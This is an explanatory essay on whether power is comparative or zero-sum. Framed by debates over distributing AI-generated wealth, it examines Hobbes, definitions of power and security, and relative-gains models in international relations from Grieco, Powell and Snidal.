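# Is power a relative good that prosperity cannot supply?

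## What it means to call power a relative good

In social and political theory, power is the capacity of people and groups to bring things about, often by getting other people to act. Much of what makes up a standard of living doesn't depend on what anyone else owns. A heated flat stays warm however rich the neighbors become. Writers have long held that power is different because it consists at least partly in one's position relative to others. If they are right, a country could grow much richer, and share the money generously, without making its weaker members any safer or giving them more say. This centuries-old question has become practical as American billionaires work out their own remedies for AI-fueled inequality, which Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes, and as critics respond. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* argues that remedies such as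 cash payments "misread the nature of political and economic power".

Suppose a household's real income rises tenfold over twenty years, while the lawyers, force and other means available to those who could coerce it, such as the town's main employer, a landlord or whoever runs the local police, grow a hundredfold. If the household could once spend $2,000 on fighting a lawsuit and its opponent $20,000, they can now spend $20,000 and $2 million. The opponent's spending advantage has grown from 10:1 to 100:1, even though the household has ten times as much to spend.

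The household has gained a great deal. It eats better and sees better doctors, and the growth of other people's fortunes does not undo that. It has also gained some protection from people who could coerce it. A family with a year's rent in the bank has less to fear from dismissal, and one that can pay for a move can leave a bad landlord. But although nobody took any money from the household, its chances are now worse in a direct contest, such as a lawsuit that goes to whichever side can keep paying, or a fight over a planning rule in which both sides buy advertising. And if its larger income comes from those same powerful people, they can now threaten to stop paying.

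### Power, security and influence

Power-to is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, while power-over is an agent's ability to control or direct what another agent does. The usual model for power-over comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) presents this definition alongside rival accounts.

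Theorists disagree about how power-to and power-over are related. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, treats power-to as basic and denies that all social power reduces to power over others. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, considers them two aspects of a single concept, since power-to also refers to social relations. Keith Dowding similarly distinguishes "outcome power" from "social power". In a passage quoted in *Power and Luck* (2012), he says that an actor exercises social power by deliberately changing another's incentives. The household's money increases its power-to immediately, but it increases its power-over only if somebody who matters responds to sums of that size.

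Security is a low probability that what one already has will come to harm. This definition follows David Baldwin, a scholar of international relations, whose wording Jo (2014) gives as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". An older definition by Arnold Wolfers, which Schäfer quotes in *The Concept of Security*, separates the absence of threats from the absence of fear, and a person can have one without the other. Most of this literature concerns states, but Baldwin (1997) says in *The concept of security* that most of his analysis applies equally to individuals and families. He also regards security and power as easily distinguishable concepts. A household's probability of harm depends on whether anyone would try to harm it as well as on whether they would succeed, so the definition does not require a household to be strong in order to be secure.

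Influence is the difference an agent makes to what other people decide, by any means from argument to payment. Some writers draw the line between influence and power differently. In the 1960s, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz reserved "power" for cases involving a threat of severe sanctions and called anything milder "influence". Baldwin used the two words interchangeably in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979).

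Getting what one wants is also different from having power. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, cites Brian Barry's point that when the outcomes an agent desires occur without the agent's intervention, they are not evidence of that agent's power. For Dowding, a change in other people's preferences changes an actor's luck but not the actor's power. A tenant with a kind landlord may therefore have very little power and still be quite secure for as long as the landlord remains kind.

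### Three claims in one word

People who call power "relative" may mean that it is relational, comparative, or zero-sum. These are separate claims, and much of the disagreement about power comes from confusing them.

Power is relational if it depends on how other people act or are disposed to act. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, retells an example from Bachrach and Baratz in which a sentry levels his gun at an unarmed intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder is a soldier, he may stop because soldiers obey sentries, in which case the gun isn't why he stopped. If he has come to die, the gun gives the sentry no power over him. With the same gun, the sentry's power varies with what the intruder values. Guzzini warns that "relational" does not mean "relative" in the sense of one's own power minus everyone else's.

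Two friends who can lift a piano together but not alone have power that is relational but not comparative. Each can lift it only if the other is willing to help, but neither's power comes from being stronger than the other. If one of them gets stronger, both can move heavier pianos.

The relational nature of power-over does not imply that there must be "a fixed quantity" of it, though RSA's blog post *Who's got the power?* (2012) infers that it does. Baldwin points out that on Dahl's conception, A's ability to get B to do something can rise at the same time as B's ability to get A to do something. For example, when two firms come to rely on each other's parts, each can press the other harder than before.

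Power is comparative if it depends on having more or less of something than others have. If two runners train all winter and each takes a minute off her time, neither runner's gain slows the other, so speed is variable-sum, meaning that the total can rise or fall. But winning depends on who is faster, and because both improved by the same amount, the training has not changed who wins. The comparison does not matter to someone who only hopes to finish unhurt, as the RSA's marathon runner did.

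Winning a two-person race is zero-sum, because one runner's first place is the other's second. Margins and shares are always zero-sum too, by arithmetic. If one runner leads by ten seconds, the other trails by ten, and two parties' shares of a total must add up to one. A comparative good can avoid being zero-sum only if the comparison decides something other than rank, margin or share. Suppose the race is a heat, and everyone who finishes within thirty seconds of the winner goes through to the final. Qualifying is comparative, since a time that is good enough against one rival may be too slow against a faster one, yet both runners can qualify. Safety may work the same way, since how safe each of two neighbors is can depend on how strong the other is, and both can still be safe.

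Power is zero-sum, or constant-sum, if the total is fixed, so that one party's gain is another's equal loss. On a nine-member council, for example, a party can gain a seat only by taking it from someone else. Observers often mistake mere inequality of power for a zero-sum relation. Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, cautions that if A is more powerful than B, it does not follow that A is powerful because B is weak, and cites Dowding, who calls this mistake the "blame fallacy". The international relations theorist Robert Gilpin moved from a comparison to a fixed total in one sentence, writing that "power is always relative" and that one state's gain is by necessity another's loss.

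Abizadeh's analysis helps to show when power is comparative. Social power, on his account, is an agent's capacity, in a given social structure, to effect outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others, and either group may be empty. An agent's strength has to be compared with that of opponents only when somebody resists, and the strength of the agent's helpers then matters too. The household is better off in every project that nobody opposes, and its trouble lies in the projects that somebody does oppose.

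### The argument in steps

The modern form of the argument concerns wealth produced by AI. It divides people into controllers, who command the most capable AI systems and the computing power they run on, and recipients, who receive a share of the wealth without commanding the systems. It then runs:

1. Power is comparative: how much of it people have depends on how their capacities compare with those of others who might oppose them.
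2. People's security and influence depend on their power.
3. Sharing wealth raises only what recipients hold in absolute terms.
4. Controllers' capacities grow faster than recipients' holdings do.
5. So recipients are no safer, and have no more influence, than they were before the sharing began.

These steps do not require power to be zero-sum. The controllers need not take anything from the recipients, and the total may grow enormously. A proof that everyone's capacities can rise together therefore does not refute the argument. Showing that power is relational, however, does not establish step 1, as the example of the friends with the piano makes clear.

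The argument is weakest at the phrase "depend on" in step 2, which has two readings. If security depends only on the ratio *r*/*c*, where *r* is the recipients' capacities and *c* is the controllers', then multiplying *r* by ten and *c* by a hundred leaves a tenth of the old ratio. Recipients are then *less* safe than before, and the conclusion in step 5 is too mild. If security also depends on other things, such as the absolute level of *r* or the protection of courts, nothing follows without knowing how much each contributes. The second reading is easy to believe, but only the first supports the conclusion, and the first is much harder to defend because the tenant with the kind landlord is already a counterexample.

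Those who identify power with superiority and those who identify it with ability disagree about step 1. The dispute over whether a society's total power can grow also concerns this step, because if people can gain power together by cooperating, power is only partly a matter of comparison with opponents.

Three disputes bear on step 2. The first is whether safety depends only on the ratio of the two sides' strengths or also on their absolute size. Researchers can test this with contest models, which calculate each side's chance of winning from its strength or effort. The second is whether a modest defense can stop a much larger attack. If it can, a household may be safe from a rival a hundred times as strong. The third is whether a court or a constitution can protect people who could never protect themselves.

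The contested word in step 3 is "only". Some things money buys, such as a good lawyer, get more expensive as others grow richer, but a vaccine protects the person who gets it just as well however rich everyone else becomes. The debates over positional goods and over fixed ends whose means depend on what others have are both about how much of security and influence is like the lawyer. The political theorist Iris Marion Young gave a different reason to accept the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, she held that power is a relation and that people are wrong to think of it as something they can possess and redistribute. On this view, a government that mails checks has redistributed money but may or may not have changed anyone's power.

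Step 4 is a factual claim, and it raises the problem of measurement. "A hundredfold" suggests a common unit, but Guzzini denies that power has one, because its resources, unlike market goods, have no standard price. Baldwin illustrates this with a mayoral election in New Haven, where a candidate who threatened voters with nuclear attack would guarantee his own defeat. A rise in someone's capacities is bad for the household only to the extent that those capacities work against households. For AI, this depends on what the systems can do, who commands them, and whether one should count shares of the total or absolute amounts.

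One could also object to the growing gap on grounds other than safety. In *The Pecking Order*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people have claims against being subordinate to others in a hierarchy built on asymmetries of power, authority or regard. Someone who accepts this has a complaint even if the controllers never harm anybody. But that complaint is about inferiority and does not support the prediction that recipients will be no safer.

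Five competing views of power bear on these steps. The oldest is that power is superiority, or in Hobbes's words "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Other writers, including the philosopher Peter Morriss, identify power with the ability to effect outcomes, which everyone can in principle have more of at once. A third group treats power as a positional good, one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. A fourth, narrower view is that power is comparative only in contests, where one side can succeed only if another fails. The fifth view, held by republican political theorists, is that good laws can substitute for strength. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defends their ideal of non-domination against a critic who would replace it with non-subordination.

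## Power as superiority over rivals: Hobbes's argument

In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes first defined a man's power without comparing him to anyone else. It consisted of his faculties of body and mind, such as strength and knowledge, and whatever they helped him acquire, including riches, authority and friends. But Hobbes then argued that because one man's power "resisteth and hindereth" the effects of another's, power is "no more, but the excess" of one person's power above another's. He explained that equal powers destroy one another when they are opposed.

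### Opposed powers cancel

In this argument, a person's power is their strength minus their rival's. If Ann pushes a cart with a force of 10 and Ben pushes back with a force of 8, the cart moves as though Ann were pushing alone with a force of 2. If Ben becomes as strong as Ann, the cart stays still when both push as hard as they can. Power measured as this difference is zero-sum. Growth in equal proportion does not help Ben. If both become ten times as strong, the ratio of their strengths stays the same, but Ann's lead rises from 2 to 20.

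Sandra Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, illustrates the point with two people racing for an apple. The faster one gets it, and the slower one's speed achieves nothing. If both trained and improved equally, the slower one would still go hungry.

But there is only one apple, and both runners want it. If there were two apples, or if the slower runner preferred pears, both would eat. Hobbes bases his conclusion on one person's power getting in the way of another's, so it holds only where that happens. Field points out that friendship, which Hobbes lists as a power, does not fit his definition of power as excess, because when two friends act together their strengths add up instead of canceling.

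Hobbes also thought that the passions involve comparison with others. For him, to honor a man is to acknowledge that he has more power than his rival, and glory is the feeling that comes from imagining that one has more power than a competitor. He thought that people who gain riches or honors want more of them, and that those who reach the top in one field take up another as long as they think anyone is ahead of them in anything. His examples are the Roman emperors Nero, who took up music and poetry, and Commodus, who fought as a gladiator.

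Hobbes summed up the passions by comparing life to a race with no goal "but being foremost". Glory is seeing others behind, humility is seeing them ahead, misery is always being overtaken, and happiness is always overtaking the next runner. In such a race, making everyone faster would make nobody happier. But Hobbes admitted that the comparison does not hold at every point, and he offered it as a way of seeing and remembering the passions. It describes how people feel about being ahead or behind, but does not show that every use of power is a race.

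### Power as present means

Eleven years later Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defined a person's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent good". The good is "apparent" because the person may be wrong about what is good for him. This definition doesn't mention rivals. A farmer's plow is power because it helps him produce a harvest, even if he has no neighbors. Friends and servants are power too, because they are "strengths united". Hobbes says that power, like fame, grows as it proceeds, partly because a reputation for power attracts people who need protection.

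Hobbes still relies on comparison in places. He defines natural power as the "eminence" of the faculties, and his first example is extraordinary strength, so ordinary strength apparently does not count. He also still uses subtraction to explain how an assembly decides. In the sixteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, opposing votes cancel, and the surplus on the larger side decides for the whole assembly. If sixty members vote no and forty vote yes, the remaining twenty no votes decide the matter. A tie often leaves the assembly unable to act, but in a trial it acquits the accused. A tie therefore favors whoever is content with things as they are, which suggests that a person who only wants to keep what he has needs to match his rivals but need not surpass them.

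In *Leviathan*, a person's worth is his price, which is what others would give for the use of his power. An able general commands a high price in war and a low one in peace, and the reverse is true of an honest judge. When the war ends, the general may be as able as before, but his price falls because the buyer sets it and now needs him less. Worth in this sense is relational because it depends on what other people want.

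Hobbes says that riches joined with generosity are power because they bring friends and servants. Without generosity, they expose their owner to envy, "as a prey". A household with a full barn and no friends may therefore be in more danger than when the barn was empty, even if no potential robber has grown stronger. This danger differs from that of falling behind because it comes from the household's own gain.

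Receiving riches can also cause resentment. In the chapter *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes observes that when someone they regard as an equal gives them more than they can repay, people come to hate him secretly. If the giver is an acknowledged superior, they are inclined to love him, because they have already accepted the lower place. Hobbes's point is that people take a gift they cannot repay as a sign of rank.

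### Why nobody can stop acquiring

Hobbes attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". His explanation of this desire is mostly defensive. Men do not always seek more power because they hope for greater pleasure or cannot be content with moderate power. They also seek it because they cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have unless they acquire more. Some readers have instead taken the desire for greed. Robison recounts in *The Appearance of Power in Hobbes' Leviathan* that the political philosopher Leo Strauss, for instance, called an irrational striving after power man's natural appetite.

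A farmer may want nothing more than the field that feeds his family. But if his neighbor hires ten armed men, the farmer needs armed men of his own just to keep what he has. The neighbor then has the same reason to hire more. Hobbes's own example is kings, who have the most power and still work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad. Once they feel secure, he adds, they move on to other desires, such as fame, ease or admiration, so defense is not their only motive.

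In the thirteenth chapter Hobbes extends this into an argument for striking first. People are roughly equal in ability, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others, so they have equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something they cannot both enjoy, they become enemies. A man who plants crops or builds a good house can therefore expect a group to come and take what he has, and perhaps kill him. The invaders will then face the same danger from others. The most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering other people before they can attack, until no one else is powerful enough to be dangerous.

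This can happen even if only some people are aggressive. Hobbes says that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, while others would gladly live at ease within modest bounds. According to Robison, the philosopher Gregory Kavka calls the first group dominators and the second moderates. A moderate who only defends himself will not last long among dominators, so he too has to expand, which makes him look like a dominator to his neighbors.

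But someone whom nobody can endanger has no defensive reason to keep seeking power by anticipation, and those below him have to worry about his greed or pride instead. Hobbes's argument assumes rough equality, so it applies only in part to a world in which a few controllers are far stronger than everyone else.

Hobbes's account of how much strength is enough also allows both sides to be safe. In the seventeenth chapter he says that the number of allies people need for security depends on "comparison with the enemy we fear". They have enough when the enemy's advantage is not so obviously decisive that it tempts him to attack. Small groups are unsafe because a small addition to either side can give it victory. Two extra fighters can decide a fight of three against three, but they make almost no difference when three thousand face three thousand. Two large groups can therefore each be strong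 enough to deter the other, so safety is comparative but not zero-sum.

### What changed between 1640 and 1651

Hobbes's readers disagree about how far *Leviathan* departs from the earlier book. Field argues that comparison is central to how the early texts explain who succeeds, but that Hobbes usually uses "power" in them to mean the faculties themselves. Hobbes defines glory as a sense of one's power *above* another's, which would be redundant if "power" already meant superiority. He also describes people as having equal power, but by the subtraction definition equals should have none.

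On Field's reading of *Leviathan*, a person's power depends on how other people behave. Even a talent that needs no help is useless if others prevent its owner from using it. If two people want the same apple, the slower runner may get it because friends obstruct the faster one or because the slower one can afford to buy it. Speed alone decides the outcome only in a well-regulated race. In 1640 Hobbes treated riches as honorable because they were signs of the ability that had acquired them, but in 1651 he treated riches themselves as power if they win followers. He called the sciences "small power" because few people can recognize them.

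Allegiance counts most, because loyal supporters can help with almost anything. Field grants that it has limits, since lawyer friends are no use in a street fight. Allegiance also attracts more allegiance, as people like to back whoever already has backers, and it can vanish just as quickly when followers suspect that others are leaving. Even a sovereign depends on it. Soldiers and judges carry out his orders partly because each expects the rest to do so, and Hobbes later wrote in *Behemoth* that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people".

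If Field is right, wealth can bring power when it brings supporters, but people still compare themselves with their rivals, now by their followings as well as their physical strength. When two patrons want the same apple, the one with more followers will probably get it. A follower who can serve only one of them is a gain to that patron and a loss to the other.

Robison describes two other scholars who see more continuity. Gabriella Slomp holds that power remains relational throughout Hobbes's work, because people can judge it only by comparing individuals. Philip Pettit argues that where resources are limited, what matters is having more than one's competitors, so when one person gains power, others are bound to fail. But this argument applies only where resources are limited in that way, and they are not always. Robison takes a middle position, on which power belongs to an individual but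 appears only when someone else recognizes that he has the means to get what he wants. Such recognition need not be scarce, since a town can recognize two good doctors.

The dispute over glory matters here because, if glory means superiority, no amount of growth could give it to everyone. In *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War*, Abizadeh (2020) finds that *Leviathan* moves away from the traditional view of glory as intrinsically comparative. He also finds that Hobbes dropped his earlier argument that war comes mainly from vain people who want to dominate others. According to Abizadeh, Hobbes held throughout his career that disagreement causes war, because touchy people seeking glory hear it as contempt. Abizadeh (2011) had already denied, in *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, that Hobbes traced war primarily to scarce resources or to a ruthless drive to survive.

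In *The Natural Laws of Good Manners*, Clifton Mark distinguishes two ways in which Hobbesian glory leads to conflict. People compete for recognition as better than others, and they react violently to insults. Most interpreters treat the reaction to insults as part of the desire to be better. Mark points out that, on this reading, Hobbes's advice to acknowledge one another as equals for the sake of peace makes no sense, since people who crave superiority should find it insulting to be treated as equals.

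If Abizadeh and Mark are right, some of the conflict that Hobbes blamed on glory is about freedom from insult, which everyone can have at once, unlike first place. But Hobbes did not give up comparison altogether. In the seventeenth chapter of *Leviathan* he still writes that man's joy consists in comparing himself with others and that man "can relish nothing but what is eminent". Money is a poor remedy in either case, because a rich person can be insulted as easily as a poor one.

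Abizadeh's account gives fear of attack a smaller role than the argument for striking first might suggest. But that argument does not depend on why people distrust each other. A man who expects an attack because he has insulted his neighbor has as much reason to strike first as one whose neighbor wants his field.

### Why power stays zero-sum under a sovereign

Read (1991), in *Thomas Hobbes*, points out that defining power as present means does not require one person's gain to be another's loss. Of the three motives for conflict that Hobbes names, glory sets people against each other by definition. Gain need not, since people can get rich in some ways without taking anything from others, and Hobbes himself regrets that without government there is no farming, trade or industry. People who want safety have even less reason to fight, because war makes both sides less safe. In the state of nature,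 Hobbes's term for life without government, people distrust one another and so act as if every gain were someone else's loss, which leads to a worse than zero-sum result where nearly everyone loses.

A sovereign, meaning a person or assembly that everyone agrees to obey, is supposed to end this, so that people can trust agreements and prosper together. Yet Hobbes says that the power and honor of subjects vanish in the sovereign's presence, when one would expect him to say that they all become more powerful. Read asks why Hobbes keeps a zero-sum idea of power after removing the conditions that made it appropriate.

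Read finds the answer in Hobbes's physics. Hobbes held that power in nature is the same thing as cause, and that causes work in one direction. If A causes B, then B does not cause A, and if B causes C, then A causes C too. Human relations in the state of nature do not follow this pattern, since A might command B while B robs C and C kills A. Hobbes therefore designs the sovereign's command to imitate a chain of causes. A command gives no reason except the will of the person who issues it, and the subject is to act as though he had no will of his own.

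Read compares this to an army in which the general commands the colonel and the colonel commands the sergeant, as if one billiard ball were striking another. Everyone knows the sergeant also uses his own judgment, but they all pretend the order is the whole cause of what he does. Because one party is treated as the cause and the other as merely the effect, one has power exactly where the other lacks it.

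He concludes that power in Hobbes is zero-sum in one way but not in another. Once there is peace, almost everyone can gain natural power, the capacity to get what one wants, but the same is not true of artificial power, the right of command that subjects create by agreement. He compares this arrangement to a bank lending out money that depositors still count as theirs, because the subjects' riches and strength count both as their own and as instruments of the sovereign.

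Hobbes's text supports what Read says about natural power. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a monarch's riches and power come only from those of his subjects, and that no king is secure if his people are too poor or weak to fight a war. Rulers and subjects can therefore grow stronger together. Even the remark about vanishing fits, since Hobbes compares subjects in the sovereign's presence to stars in the presence of the sun, which makes them hard to see but takes none of their light.

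Read's claim about artificial power needs a correction, because zero-sum power has a fixed total and the amount of command in a society is not fixed. Subjects give up their right to govern themselves in the agreement, but it creates a power to command a whole people, which none of them had before. Adding a rank at the bottom does not weaken the top either. When a sergeant receives a new private, the general also has one more soldier. However, two parties cannot both have the final say on a particular question.

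Hobbes extends this to every question because he holds that a king whom others can limit is not sovereign. Read notes that Robert Dahl allows A to have power over B in one matter and B over A in another. Hobbes's zero-sum result therefore comes from his insistence on undivided command, and a constitution that divides command need not produce it. Under the kind of monarch he preferred, a subject whose income rose tenfold would have much more natural power but no more right to decide anything about the government.

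### When the argument applies

On Hobbes's reasoning, a rival's growing strength endangers someone only if the two want things they cannot both have, cannot trust each other, and have no one who can make them keep their agreements.

If two farmers want different fields, they don't use their strength against each other, so neither's strength cancels the other's. If they want the same field but trust each other, they can still avoid fighting. Hobbes himself recommends that people who cannot divide something share its use, take turns or draw lots. If the two runners tossed a coin for the apple, it would not matter who was faster.

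However, the loser may not accept the result. Hobbes says that in the state of nature any reasonable suspicion voids an agreement, because whoever keeps his side first puts himself at the other's mercy. A common power that can compel both sides to keep an agreement removes that reason for suspicion, and with it most of the reason to strike first. But both sides still want the same things, and they may not be safe from the enforcer. Hobbes holds that the law of nature binds a sovereign, but that his subjects may not punish him for breaking it.

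These conditions come in degrees. Hobbes points out that people who live under laws and armed officers still lock their doors at night and their chests by day. He also argues that these conditions do less harm among kings. Kings have no common enforcer, and they face each other like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies along their frontiers. But in doing so they protect their subjects' industry, so the misery of the state of nature does not follow. Rulers can therefore be rivals while their subjects grow more prosperous.

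The same test applies to a tenant whose landlord has become a hundred times richer. If a court reliably enforces the lease, then on Hobbes's argument the tenant has little reason to fear that the landlord's new wealth will threaten the home. But if lawsuits go to whichever side can keep paying, the court is not the enforcer Hobbes had in mind, and the tenant has reason to fear the landlord's greater wealth.

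## Why states that both grow richer may still feel less safe

Hobbes's argument applies most directly to states, because no court can compel a powerful state to keep its agreements. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a common enforcer "anarchy". Realists, who form one of the main schools in the field, hold that anarchy obliges each state to look after its own survival and so to watch how strong the others are becoming. On their view, two countries can both grow richer while one becomes less safe.

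### Wealth can grow for everyone, but rank cannot

The mercantilists, who shaped economic policy in early modern Europe, thought wealth and power were both zero-sum, so more for one nation meant less for another. According to Read, this led them to argue that nations enriched themselves by impoverishing their neighbors and trading partners. On this view, a country cannot gain wealth while losing power to a trading partner, because whichever country gets richer also gets stronger.

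Gilpin agrees with the mercantilists that power is relative, but rejects their view that one state can gain wealth only at another's expense. He holds that when two states both grow richer, how the gains change their relative positions matters most politically. These views are consistent. A better loom lets the same workers weave more cloth, and trade lets each country concentrate on what it makes best, so total output can rise. But if every country's output doubles, each keeps the same rank and share of the total.

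The realist John Mearsheimer wrote in 2001 that each state's overriding goal is "to maximize its share of world power". States with that goal cannot all succeed, since one state's share can rise only if another's falls. But states may want other things once they feel safe enough. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepts the basic realist premises but adds the economist's assumption that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. He thinks this helps explain why states do not keep acquiring only the means of security.

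### Why a state might refuse a profitable deal

The realist argument holds even if states are not greedy for power. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states considering cooperation must ask which of them will gain more. If the gains are split two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other.

Suppose countries A and B each produce 100 a year, spend 20 on their armies and have 80 left for everything else. A trade agreement would raise A's output to 110 and B's to 130. If B puts half of its gain into its army, it will spend 35. A then has to spend 35 to keep up, which leaves it with 75 for everything else, less than it had before the agreement, even though its economy has grown by a tenth.

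A would have been better off without the agreement, even though it cares only about what is left for its own people. Very lopsided trade can therefore be worse than no trade, as Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* also argues. But if B adds only 5 to its army, A can match it and still have 85 left. The agreement hurts A only if B's extra military spending exceeds A's whole gain of 10 and A has to match that spending unit for unit, which may be unnecessary where defense is cheap.

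States sometimes plan to use a richer economy as leverage over a rival. In a memo of June 1955, the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet bloc's economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return.

In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that other scholars had misunderstood how anarchy makes states less willing to cooperate. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they mainly want to stop others from gaining on them. In his theory, a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large.

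Grieco also proposed a formula for how much a state values a deal:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. Grieco holds that *k* is always above zero, even between allies. A state that accepts any deal with a positive *U* will accept whenever *W*/*V* is less than 1 + 1/*k*. If its *k* is 1, it accepts deals in which its partner gains less than twice as much as it does, and if its *k* is 0.1, the limit is eleven times as much. In the example above, where B gains three times as much as A, A refuses only if its *k* is 0.5 or more.

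Lieshout points out that this formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's summary of his theory. Under Grieco's verbal rule, a state that expects to gain 25 while its partner gains 60 should refuse. But with a *k* of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state accepts.

Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what will happen to a state if it refuses a deal. A country facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. The state may dislike the gap between the partners, but it has to compare its prospects with and without the deal.

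Some scholars think the contrast between absolute and relative gains is misconceived. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, argues that when two states bargain over something worth fighting for, they are dividing it, so a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other. His example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it had, and India got less than it wanted. Miller treats any goodwill that followed as a benefit of the agreement that does not change how the two sides divided the land.

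The trade agreement between states A and B creates gains of 40 that would not otherwise exist. Splitting those gains is zero-sum, but reaching the agreement is not, because both states may lose if they fail to agree on a split.

### Powell's model: the gap matters when force is cheap

Grieco was replying to liberal institutionalists, who think that states can often cooperate without a common enforcer, especially if international institutions help them. They usually illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In Miller's version, each side loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater loses nothing and the victim loses 10.

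Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each side will cheat forever once the other has cheated. Cheating then leaves a side better off by 1 in the current round but worse off by 4 in every later one. If there is always at least a one in five chance of another round, neither side gains by cheating.

But this works only if the victim survives to retaliate. Miller observes that if either player can destroy the other, they are in a different game, and adds that mafias have understood this well.

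Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) presents a model that covers both possibilities. Powell observes that earlier work had generally traced the dispute between the two schools to different assumptions about what states want. His model explains states' behavior by the constraints they face. Miller compares this to how economists treat firms. A monopolist and a firm with many competitors behave differently, but economists assume that both try to maximize profit.

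Powell's model has two states, each of which cares only about its own payoff. They choose their trade policies, and then each decides whether to attack the other. A state that has gained a large enough lead from trade can win a war, but fighting is costly.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. It uses the same two countries, leaves out ordinary military spending, and lasts two years. Without an agreement, A and B each produce 100 a year. With one, A produces 110 and B produces 130. If B is ahead by 20 or more after the first year, it can conquer A and take the 100 that A would have produced in the second year, though B then loses its 30 from trade. If B's lead is smaller, an attack ends in a stalemate.

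| Situation | Does B attack? | A's two-year total | B's two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | No | 200 | 200 |
| Agreement, and an attack costs B 80 | No | 220 | 260 |
| Agreement, and an attack costs B 50 | Yes | 110 | 280 |

When an attack would cost B 80, A signs the agreement and ignores the gap. When it would cost only 50, A foresees the attack and refuses. In both cases A wants as much wealth for itself as possible. It acts as though it cared about relative gains only when B could profit by using its lead to attack.

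Powell's central result is that states behave as realists expect when they can use force without losing too much by it, and as institutionalists expect otherwise. His abstract describes many of the differences between the two theories as special cases of his model. Falling behind, even while growing richer, is therefore dangerous to the extent that the stronger state can use its lead without losing too much itself.

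Trade can also protect the weaker country. If an attack costs 80 and B has no trade to lose, B would gain 20 by taking A's output of 100. B leaves A alone because an attack would also end its trade with A, which is worth 30 to B. That protection would disappear if B learned to make what it buys from A.

B also loses when using force takes few resources, because A refuses to sign and B gets 200 instead of 260. B would therefore gain if it could make a binding promise not to attack. If it can't, it can give A 5 of its gain each year. A then has 115 a year and B has 125, and a lead of 10 is too small to win a war. Over two years A gets 230 and B gets 250, which is better for both than having no agreement. Fear of relative gains may therefore change how states divide the profits of a deal without preventing the deal.

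A has to fear the threat of war as well as war itself. Lieshout quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who call the threat of war "the ultimate form of political pressure" among states. If B would lose only 50 by attacking, A may have to make concessions to prevent an attack. So the gap between two countries may have an effect even when they don't go to war.

### Snidal's reply: more rivals and more shared interests

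In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) grants the realist assumption that states seek relative gains and finds that doing so impedes cooperation between two states. The effect is much smaller if their interests did not form a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and smaller still when there are more than two competitors.

Suppose two states face Miller's payoffs, but each subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Cheating a cooperative partner is now worth 5, since the partner's loss of 10 counts as a gain of 5. Mutual cooperation is worth −0.5 and mutual cheating −2.5. The chance of another round must now be at least 73 percent, up from 20 percent, to keep both from cheating. If each state subtracts all of its rival's payoff, mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are both worth zero, so the threat of future cheating no longer deters either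 state.

Suppose two countries are choosing a railway gauge. If they pick the same one, trains can cross the border and each country gains 10. If they pick different ones, neither gains anything. If each subtracts half of the other's gain from its own, matching is worth 5 to each and failing to match is still worth nothing. Neither can gain by cheating, so their rivalry does little harm.

The number of states affects whether a trade agreement improves a state's relative position. Suppose A cares only about its lead over the average of all other states. If B is the only other state, the trade agreement that gives A 10 and B 30 puts A 20 further behind. In a world of five states, B's gain of 30 raises the average of the other four by only 7.5, so A's position relative to that average improves by 2.5 and A would sign.

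Refusing an agreement is also more dangerous for A when B can make it with another state. In a world of three states, A loses 5 relative to the average of the other two if it signs, but 20 if it refuses and B makes the same agreement with C. States that trade with each other gain on those that stay out, so even a jealous state has a reason to join. Read finds a harsher form of shared gain in Machiavelli's account of Rome, where the Senate and the people could gain power together only by conquering someone else.

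Writing about the world after the Cold War, Liberman (1996) similarly argues in *Trading with the Enemy* that a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting back economic cooperation when there are several great powers and alliances shift easily. He adds that economic conflict can make a potential enemy more threatening. This argument would be weaker if two states dominated the world.

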